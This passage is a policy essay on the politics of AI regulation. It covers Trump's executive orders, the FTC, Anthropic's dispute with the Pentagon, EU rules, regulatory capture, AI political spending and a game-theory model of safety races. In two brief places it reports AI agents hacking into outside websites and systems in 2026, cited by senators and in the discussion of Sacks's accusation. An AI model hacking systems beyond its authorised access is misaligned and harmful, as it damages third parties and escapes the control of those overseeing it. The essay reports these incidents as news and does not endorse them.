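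The order's defenders have two good answers to the charge that it is political. First, it cites real failures, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images it generated, and any buyer may reasonably refuse an unreliable product. Second, it applies only to what the government buys. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

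The order's wording nevertheless favours one side. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its definition of DEI covers not only suppressing facts or discriminating by race but also incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias". On a strict reading, a vendor might breach the order with a model that accurately explains research on unconscious bias, whereas a model with a nationalist slant would violate only the general ban on partisan judgements. Trump said when he signed the order that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

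The duties are milder than this language. A developer may build ideological judgements into a model if users can readily see them, and a vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that steer a model's answers). A vendor that violates its contract gets a reasonable time to fix the problem before it has to pay for the model's removal.

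The greater risk is the discretion the order gives officials. A later Democratic administration could leave the text unchanged and decide that scepticism about climate change is an "ideological dogma". Supporters of the order who would object to that have a reason to want a more precise rule now.

The December 2025 order against state AI laws differs because it doesn't regulate AI companies. It told the Attorney General to create a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list can lose part of their federal broadband funding. The order also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs", which led to the FTC's July 2026 proposal.

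Trump objected that state laws create a patchwork of 50 systems, force companies to build in ideological bias, and sometimes regulate activity beyond the state's borders. The bias objection explains little of what the order does. The broadband penalty depends on whether a law is onerous, so a state could lose funding over a safety reporting rule that has nothing to do with race or sex. The objection is an extra argument, rather than a pretext, for the order's openly declared policy of "global AI dominance" through minimal regulation.

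### Whether each side does what it accuses the other of

The Biden and Trump administrations both wrote their own views about race and sex into AI policy to a considerable extent. Each presented its views as neutral, with Biden's administration describing them as a matter of civil rights and Trump's as a matter of truth.

Biden's order and Colorado's law mostly concerned decisions, such as who gets a loan or an apartment, while Trump's July order concerns what chatbots tell people. That comes closer to controlling opinions, but the order covers only models the government buys.

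The FTC's proposal would weaken that limit. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency would use its power over unfair or deceptive practices against companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones. The proposal would apply to the private market, where Trump had advised hesitation a year earlier. The FTC (2026) criticised Colorado's law because it "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC would judge which outputs are accurate enough under the proposal, and that the vague wording would let officials improperly pressure developers.

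The FTC can answer that it objects only to hidden steering, and that a company that discloses its slant deceives nobody. EFF thinks compulsory disclaimers make the interference with speech worse. Even if the FTC is right about disclosure, its staff would still have to decide which design choices are ideological and which make a model more accurate. Republicans did not trust Colorado's officials to make much the same judgement.

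### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A decision to act against one company is harder to judge than a written rule, which can be compared with its stated aims. The best-documented example in AI is a dispute over a Pentagon purchase. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

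Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

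The Pentagon had relied on two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Anthropic won in California, where a federal judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI.

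Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by 2 votes to 1. The majority's main reason was that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions the department considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

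The rulings are legally compatible because they concern different designations. They also fit the idea that officials can have mixed motives. An army has good reason to avoid software that its maker might disable during an operation, whether in its own systems or a contractor's. But the timing supports Anthropic. The department had a contract for Claude on the company's terms and declared it a security risk only five days after the refusal. If the terms were the only problem, the Pentagon could have ended the contract without restricting its contractors.

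The most useful evidence would be how the Pentagon treated another supplier that insisted on the same limits but never criticised it in public. Designating that company too would make the department's security explanation look much stronger, whereas simply buying from somebody else would do the same for Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.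 Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

There is little public evidence so far that the FTC is punishing the two companies for calling for regulation that the White House opposed, though the suspicion is natural. The FTC is using a power it has held for decades, and it said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands for testimony. The incidents also worried people with no obvious quarrel with either company. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited recent cases of "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems".

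The agency's next steps will be more informative. In ordinary enforcement, officials apply a standard that existed before the dispute, ask for the same documents from every company with comparable incidents, and end the case once the company has fixed the problem. If two companies had equally serious incidents, and the FTC closed its file on the one that had praised the president but demanded years of monitoring from the one that had criticised him, that would be strong evidence of punishment. So would a settlement that required a company to change its lobbying or its chatbot's politics, because neither is related to a security failure.

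An investigation can do some of this damage even if it never leads to a penalty. Lawyers are expensive, and other companies may keep quiet to avoid the same treatment.

### Whether EU rules target American companies

In August 2025, Trump wrote that foreign digital taxes and rules for digital services and markets were all designed to harm or discriminate against American technology, and that they exempted China's largest companies. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies and named Mistral, France's leading AI developer, among its examples.

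The charge is strongest against the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on very large online platforms. By 2024 the European Commission had designated seven companies under it. Six were American or had an American parent, and the seventh was ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Defenders of the law reply that it selects companies by turnover, market value and number of users, and that the largest platforms in Europe happen to be American.

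The charge of protectionism fits the AI Act less well. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters by the units of text in its training data, and then by six. Mistral's Large 2, released in 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so it would reach the threshold with about 13.5 trillion units of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion that year. The threshold is low enough to cover models from Mistral, Europe's leading developer, and a protectionist could easily have set it higher.

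The Act's rules for high-risk systems reach even more European companies, because they apply to the banks, employers and manufacturers that use AI as well as its developers. Those companies were among the first to ask for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. In late 2023, before the Act was final, the governments of France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding rules for the most general models with codes of conduct. American companies and the Trump administration also pressed for relief, but European companies would have had little reason to oppose the Act if it protected them.

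This doesn't prove that the EU had no commercial goals, and the Commission itself talks about global leadership. American companies may also bear more of the cost in practice, since they train most of the largest models. But anyone who infers discrimination from that alone is reasoning from unequal effects, which the Justice Department rejects in Colorado. It argues there that the state may not make companies prevent an unintentional "disparate impact".

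### How partisan support for AI rules is

American voters are less divided about AI than these disputes suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, reports that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. People who dislike the pace will not necessarily support any given law, but neither party can easily use this worry against the other when most voters in both parties share it.

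Members of Congress have also worked across party lines, and Solender lists several joint bills that gained attention in September 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require a "kill switch" that a human can operate. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, were then promoting the FRONTIER Act.

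All three bills deal with dangerous or uncontrolled systems, while the bitter fights over Biden's order, Colorado's law and "woke AI" were mainly about race, sex and political opinions. So the charge of partisanship is much more convincing against rules on fairness and speech than against rules on catastrophic risk.

Stricter proposals attract less agreement. Of the three strictest bills before Congress in early December, only the SAFE AI Act had any Republican backing. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned in September against smothering American innovation. OpenAI supported bipartisan Senate talks on a bill that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

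The dispute over who should regulate AI crosses party lines. Colorado Governor Polis, a Democrat, publicly supported a Republican attempt to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The privacy group EPIC notes that 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed it, including Colorado's.

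## Whether AI rules serve the companies and groups that ask for them

A company can gain from a strict AI rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, or from a weak one that spares it a stricter rule. Most complaints about regulatory capture in AI concern strict rules, which were also Stigler's main worry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that covers both. A policy counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes good rules that companies lobbied for and bad rules that legislators came up with on their own.

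### How a costly rule can profit a large company

Some compliance work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose a rule makes every AI developer publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and keep staff on call to report incidents, at a total cost of $4 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance. A developer with $80 million would spend 5%, which is half its profit if it normally keeps 10% of its revenue.

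The large developer might come out ahead. If three of these small companies closed and all their customers moved to it, it would gain $240 million in revenue. At the same 10% margin, it would earn another $24 million, compared with its $4 million in compliance costs. So a company that supports a costly rule may not be making a sacrifice.

Legislators can remove much of this advantage by exempting small developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to newly trained models only if they cost at least $100 million to train, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. Its successor, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $80 million company would avoid most or all of the cost that the largest developers would pay in full. It is hard to argue that such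 a law exists to protect large developers from start-ups.

Large developers could still use such a law against each other. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big company may want its existing practices written into law, because it would then need to spend little more while its competitors had to catch up.

Fixed compliance costs also matter less at the frontier than elsewhere. If training a model costs $1 billion, spending $4 million on compliance adds only 0.4%, and a start-up that cannot raise $1 billion could not compete even without the rules. Small companies that adapt other people's models are more exposed because, without a large training bill, compliance is a bigger share of their costs.

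### How companies can influence what officials know and want

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, and that these companies have their own interests at stake. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the same dependence in September 2026, when he called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people developing the technology (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

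A company can take advantage of this without lying. Suppose a safety test will probably cost $1 million but might cost $5 million, and the regulator thinks it is worth $3 million to the public. If the company presents only its highest estimate, the regulator may drop a test that would have been worth having.

Companies can also influence which questions officials consider. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies warning that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or steering discussion toward technical details that outsiders struggle to debate. A company's voluntary standards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, can become the starting point for a law. That policy commits Anthropic to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Wei and colleagues add that this influence is not always harmful. Someone has to write the first draft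 of a standard, and a developer may write a good one.

Research funding works more slowly. University researchers often lack the computing power to study large models, so they depend on companies that have it and may end up studying what is useful to those companies. The same former staffer said companies can support academics who already agree with them, for instance by endowing a professorship or offering a seat on an advisory board, so they don't have to pay anyone to change their mind.

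Companies also sometimes fund technical advisers inside government. The staffer thought this extra expertise makes a congressional office somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. That could be a sign of capture, or people who understand a technology may simply write more sensible rules for it.

Lastly, people move between government and industry. Wei and colleagues mention Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising technology companies. He co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. In Washington, Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

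An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy potential employers, even if nobody makes an offer. Officials can also have money at stake while in office. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers found many examples of AI companies making large political donations and of officials owning shares in companies that the government regulates.

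### What policy experts feared in 2024

To learn which of these mechanisms matter most in American AI policy, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They showed each interviewee a table of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them European. The researchers did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI.

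| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or selectively release facts | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to prestigious engineers and executives | 7 |
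| Media capture | Companies influence journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give to campaigns or officials | 4 |

Most of the interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other thought AI developers were not yet seeking barriers against competitors because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason is much weaker now that AI companies earn billions.

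Most interviewees also denied that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many thought industry had a worrying amount of influence.

The counts show which channels a small group of informed outsiders noticed, not how often each channel changed a law, which is much harder to find out. The interviews also predate the fight over SB 1047 and the large sums that AI companies' founders and investors have since put into elections, so donations would probably rank higher today.

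### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

The best-known charge of regulatory capture concerns strict rules, which few of these experts feared. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held Anthropic principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

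Sacks's accusation is true only if Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI, the resulting fear leads states to regulate, the new laws hurt competitors more than Anthropic, and the company wants this result.

The claim about start-ups is the weakest, at least for California's SB 53, which largely spares them. The claim of exaggeration has become harder to defend since models began hacking into outside systems in 2026, though a company can be right about hacking and still overstate the risk of extinction. The claim about Anthropic's intentions is nearly impossible to check without its internal messages.

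Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his profession tends to do well when AI start-ups face few rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because the companies that make them often have something to gain. But Sacks's interests don't refute his argument, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute its warnings. People without an obvious stake share part of his concern. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and that captured rules could cause various harms and injustices.

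### Whether a worried company should slow down alone

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, Sacks wrote in a post that the companies should go ahead and slow down, and "stop pretending" that they need anyone's permission. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted the post with approval. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an exception from antitrust law to form a cartel. He also thought slowing down was in their own interest, because a company whose model enables a serious cyberattack could face huge liability claims, and because customers prefer reliable products.

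Johnson took a similar view. On CNN, he said that AI companies could halt their work at any time and that Congress should resist imposing an emergency moratorium, Phifer reported. Two weeks later, he still hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary", according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026).

But a company that slows down alone may achieve very little. Suppose four equally advanced companies each expect to reach a dangerous capability in 12 months. If one of them stops for six months, the other three still reach it in 12 months, so the capability arrives no later and the cautious company loses customers. If a rule delays all four by six months, the capability arrives after 18 months and no company falls behind the others.

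So a company would prefer the common rule if it sincerely feared the capability, but also if it wanted to look responsible without falling behind or wanted to keep its lead.

Sacks's suggestion makes more sense for a company with a large lead. If the cautious company were six months ahead of everyone else, it could stop for six months and the capability would arrive later. A company that thinks its own next model might kill many people also has a moral reason not to build it, whatever its competitors do. And it can improve its security or run more tests without asking the federal government for anything.

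But Sacks objects to the obvious alternative to legislation, an agreement among the companies themselves. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and he opposes suspending it for them. This leaves each company to act alone, which is when slowing down hurts it most and delays the danger least.

*Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Johnson also argued that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. If that is a good reason not to slow the companies by law, it is also a reason for them not to slow down voluntarily. Johnson could reply that companies can speed up again more quickly than Congress can repeal a law, but that would support a flexible rule as much as no rule.

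### What the rise in Anthropic's shares shows

In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that nobody had said which upcoming model would be delayed because of this caution. Anthropic answered that complaint on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened.

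A cynic could say that a delay isn't a sacrifice if it raises the share price. The rise also fits Sacks's claim that caution is simply good business. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay, the shares would probably have fallen.

But there are other explanations. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which would suggest that its technology was further ahead than people thought. Amodei also proposed federal rules in the same post, and investors may have expected them to help the company. Or the whole market may have risen that morning. Newly listed shares often move by several percentage points without any news.

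To separate the effect of the delay from these others, an analyst would at least have to compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies that morning. Even if the comparison isolated that effect, it would show only what investors expected. Amodei might still have delayed the model out of real concern and been pleasantly surprised by the market.

### Company lobbying and SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that large companies generally want strict rules to keep out competitors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

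Most big developers fought a bill that exempted small competitors, which is good evidence against the claim that they sought a barrier to entry as a group. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which took a different position. A company can seek an advantage from a rule that its rivals oppose, and may do so because the rule would cost those rivals more.

The lobbying could be an example of the capture that most of Wei's interviewees feared, in which companies obtain rules that are too weak. But the veto would count as capture only if it went against the public interest, and people disagree about whether it did. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which protected small developers, but Newsom gave this as a reason for rejecting it, arguing that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

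Industry lobbying was already substantial before the vote. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a member of the AI safety community, counted 30 Meta lobbyists working on AI and reported that IBM had about ten working on it full time. It also noted that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. Wei and colleagues likewise found that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

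That gap is more informative than the number of lobbyists. A company that praises a bill in public and asks for loopholes in private probably cares more about its reputation than about the bill. Anthropic faced similar criticism in October 2026, when the draft federal bill it had been circulating turned out to be weaker than one already before the House.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their backers also tried to influence who would write the rules. They had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). These groups included super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026)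 reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

The AI industry was divided over regulation. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, though such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigns.

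The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more, but the race did not go to an opponent of AI rules. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

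Later spending was less ambitious. Just before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

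These figures show that people with a financial interest in AI rules will pay a lot to influence them, and that some pay for stricter rules. The money may have had an effect despite the failures. Legislators may avoid a subject because they fear what a super PAC might spend against them, and election results would not show that.

A good winning record would not have proved much either. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. Its overall success rate of about 92% therefore mostly reflected its choice of races.

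### Philanthropic funding of AI policy staff

Critics of AI regulation point out that its supporters also spend money, some of it on the salaries of people working in government. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic.

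Some academics see this influence as ideological. Transformer reported that the computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji have accused the safety community of drawing attention to speculative risks and away from present harms such as algorithmic bias. Transformer replied that safety groups' spending on policy was tiny compared with that of the technology giants.

Both may be right. A few well-placed advisers can matter more than a large lobbying budget, because overworked legislators tend to rely on whoever in the office understands the subject. But the salaries don't show what the advisers recommended or whether anyone listened. To find out, a researcher could compare how members of Congress acted on AI before and after a funded adviser arrived, and how similar members without one acted over the same period. Even then, the adviser may not explain the difference, because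 legislators who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to want one.

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic also gives critics a reason to suspect a financial motive, though a donor who mainly wanted a return would have had more direct ways to get one. A simpler explanation is that he and the foundation gave money because they believed in the cause. In Yandle's terms, that would make them Baptists, even if they owned some shares in a bootlegger.

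### Dean Ball's argument about other organised groups

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, thinks critics who look only at AI companies miss the larger danger, which is that many more groups outside the industry could try to influence a central AI regulator. Lawyers, schools, health care providers and media companies may all lose income to AI, and many of them have long experience in politics. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

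Ball explained how this might happen in a Hyperdimensional essay written while California was considering SB 1047. He imagined that the state had created an office to prevent catastrophes from frontier models, but that no catastrophes occurred. The office's staff would have little to do and would want to prove their value.

Meanwhile, many parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. The worried teachers' union asks legislators to act. Legislators ask the office whether the models are biased or meet the state's standards for schools, because the office knows more about them than anyone else in government. It has no authority over education, but it depends on the legislators for its budget. So it rereads the developer's safety paperwork, decides the assurances are inadequate, and demands internal records or encourages a lawsuit. The next year, the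 grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers.

Ball argues that officials can turn a sound rule to other uses once organised groups discover it, even if nobody lies and the original law had a good safety reason. The bill at the time made this easier, because the office could lower the computing threshold at will for models adapted from a larger one. Ball thought the office might use this power to bring almost any model relevant to education or legal services under its control.

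The story is a prediction, not evidence that a regulator has behaved this way. The teachers' union could also ask the legislature to restrict AI tutors directly, with or without an office for frontier models. One reader commented on Ball's essay that having no regulator might be worse, because after a scandal politicians would write rules in a panic, and those rules would probably be broader and subject to the same pressures.

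Careful drafting can also reduce the danger, and legislators later removed the office from SB 1047. Ball's argument is most persuasive against rules that give officials broad power to decide which models a company may release, because a group that wants to block a model then needs to persuade only one office.

### Dave Karpf's objection to letting AI executives set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, is as suspicious of Anthropic as Sacks is, but he wants the government to do more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried. But he thinks commercial ambition matters more to Amodei, who was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

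Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei made them. The proposals would have the government require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

His most detailed objection is to Amodei's plan to give independent evaluators desks inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator with the same skills earned $80,000, he argues, they would eventually apply to join the company. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, he thinks the money would come from Anthropic's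 investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

The point about pay is convincing, and it applies to any inspector whose best career move is to join the company they inspect. The claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic is less convincing, because a common limit on the pace of development might preserve its lead but would also delay the more capable products its investors are counting on.

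Nolan reported that Amodei has since asked lawmakers to require embedded evaluators. That answers the complaint that he wanted the industry to police itself, but leaves open who would employ the evaluators. Government evaluators, such as those in the draft SAFE AI Act, would not depend on a company for their salaries, but they would probably earn far less than the engineers they work beside. Congress could make them wait two years before joining a company they had inspected, though fewer qualified people would then want the job.

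## How a safety rule changes a race: the game-theory models

The effect of a safety rule on a race depends on how developers respond to it and to each other. There is little data on this, so much of the argument relies on simplified mathematical models. The model that deals most directly with regulation is in *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues. They found that in a short race, making everyone work safely benefits the developers if the risk of disaster is moderate, changes little if it is high, and leaves them worse off if it is low.

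### A race between two developers

Two developers compete to reach a valuable capability, which takes W rounds of careful work. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions at a cost of c, or ignore them at no cost and work s times as fast. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, a developer that always ignores the precautions finishes in about 67 rounds.

The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together split it. In every round, developers also share a smaller benefit, b, which stands for sales of their current products. The faster developer gets the larger share of b.

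A developer that always ignores precautions has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it ignores them half the time, it runs half that risk. In the basic model, the disaster hurts nobody else.

These assumptions give each developer the following average payoff per round:

| | Against a safe competitor | Against an unsafe competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
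| Unsafe developer | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/2W + b/2) |

An unsafe developer collects the prize in fewer rounds, so its average prize per round is higher by a factor of s, even when both developers are unsafe and neither beats the other.

In many of their calculations, Han and colleagues set c at 1, b at 4, s at 1.5, W at 100 and B at 10,000. Two safe developers then earn 51 each per round, of which 50 comes from the prize. A safe developer that faces an unsafe one loses the race and earns only 0.6. The other payoffs depend on the risk of disaster:

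| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 |
| 50% | 51 | 38.5 | 76.2 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 |

At a risk of 50%, each developer would earn 51 if both were safe and 38.5 if both were unsafe. But each earns more by ignoring the precautions, whatever the other does. Against a safe competitor it earns 76.2 instead of 51, and against an unsafe one it earns 38.5 instead of 0.6.

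### When a safety rule helps

The model calls a race short if the prize, spread over the rounds, is much larger than the benefit from current products. The terms with b and c then hardly matter. Two safe developers earn about B/2W each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for both when (1 − p_r) × s is less than 1, which means that

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out what developers would do without a rule, Han and colleagues imagine a population of them that race in pairs. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally one tries something else at random. In a large population, safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour if it earns more against a competitor that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer earns B/2W against a safe competitor and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r)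 × sB/W against the first and half as much against the second, which adds up to (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W. Safe behaviour therefore spreads unaided only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If s is 1.5, the two bounds are about 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, developers ignore precautions, although they would all gain from a rule that made everyone take them. At a risk of 50%, for example, such a rule would raise the average payoff by about a third, from 38.5 to 51. At a risk of 20%, it would lower the payoff by about a sixth, from 61.6 to 51, because developers would give up a lot of speed to avoid a fairly small risk. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers choose safety without a rule.

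But rules may be more useful at high risks than the model implies. Even at a risk of 90%, a developer facing an unsafe competitor earns 7.7 if it ignores precautions and 0.6 if it follows them. Two developers that are already cutting corners could therefore both stay unsafe, since neither would gain by becoming safe alone. In the model, random experiments and imitation eventually lead them to become safe. A handful of real companies might not have time for that, so a rule could still help them.

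More competitors also make a rule more useful. With five developers, the lower bound stays at 33%, but the upper bound rises to 94%. A larger group is more likely to include a developer who ignores precautions, and one such developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

### Why long races need less regulation

In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about earnings from their current products, so speed is worth much less. Not counting the risk of disaster, an unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round while its safe competitor earns 0.6. In a short race, the same speed would win the unsafe developer the whole prize.

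With the same values of b, c and s, two developers in a long race are better off acting safely if the risk exceeds 50%, and always-safe behaviour spreads without a rule above about 64%. A rule therefore helps between these two levels, a range of about 14 percentage points, compared with 45 in the short race.

Detection can remove even this need. Han and colleagues consider the chance that someone discovers unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing from its products in that round. If this happens half the time, safe behaviour spreads at any level of risk, even though both developers would be better off unsafe when the risk is below 33%. The paper concludes that governments may then need to encourage risk-taking. In a short race, detection makes little difference because the developer loses only one round's sales and can still win the prize.

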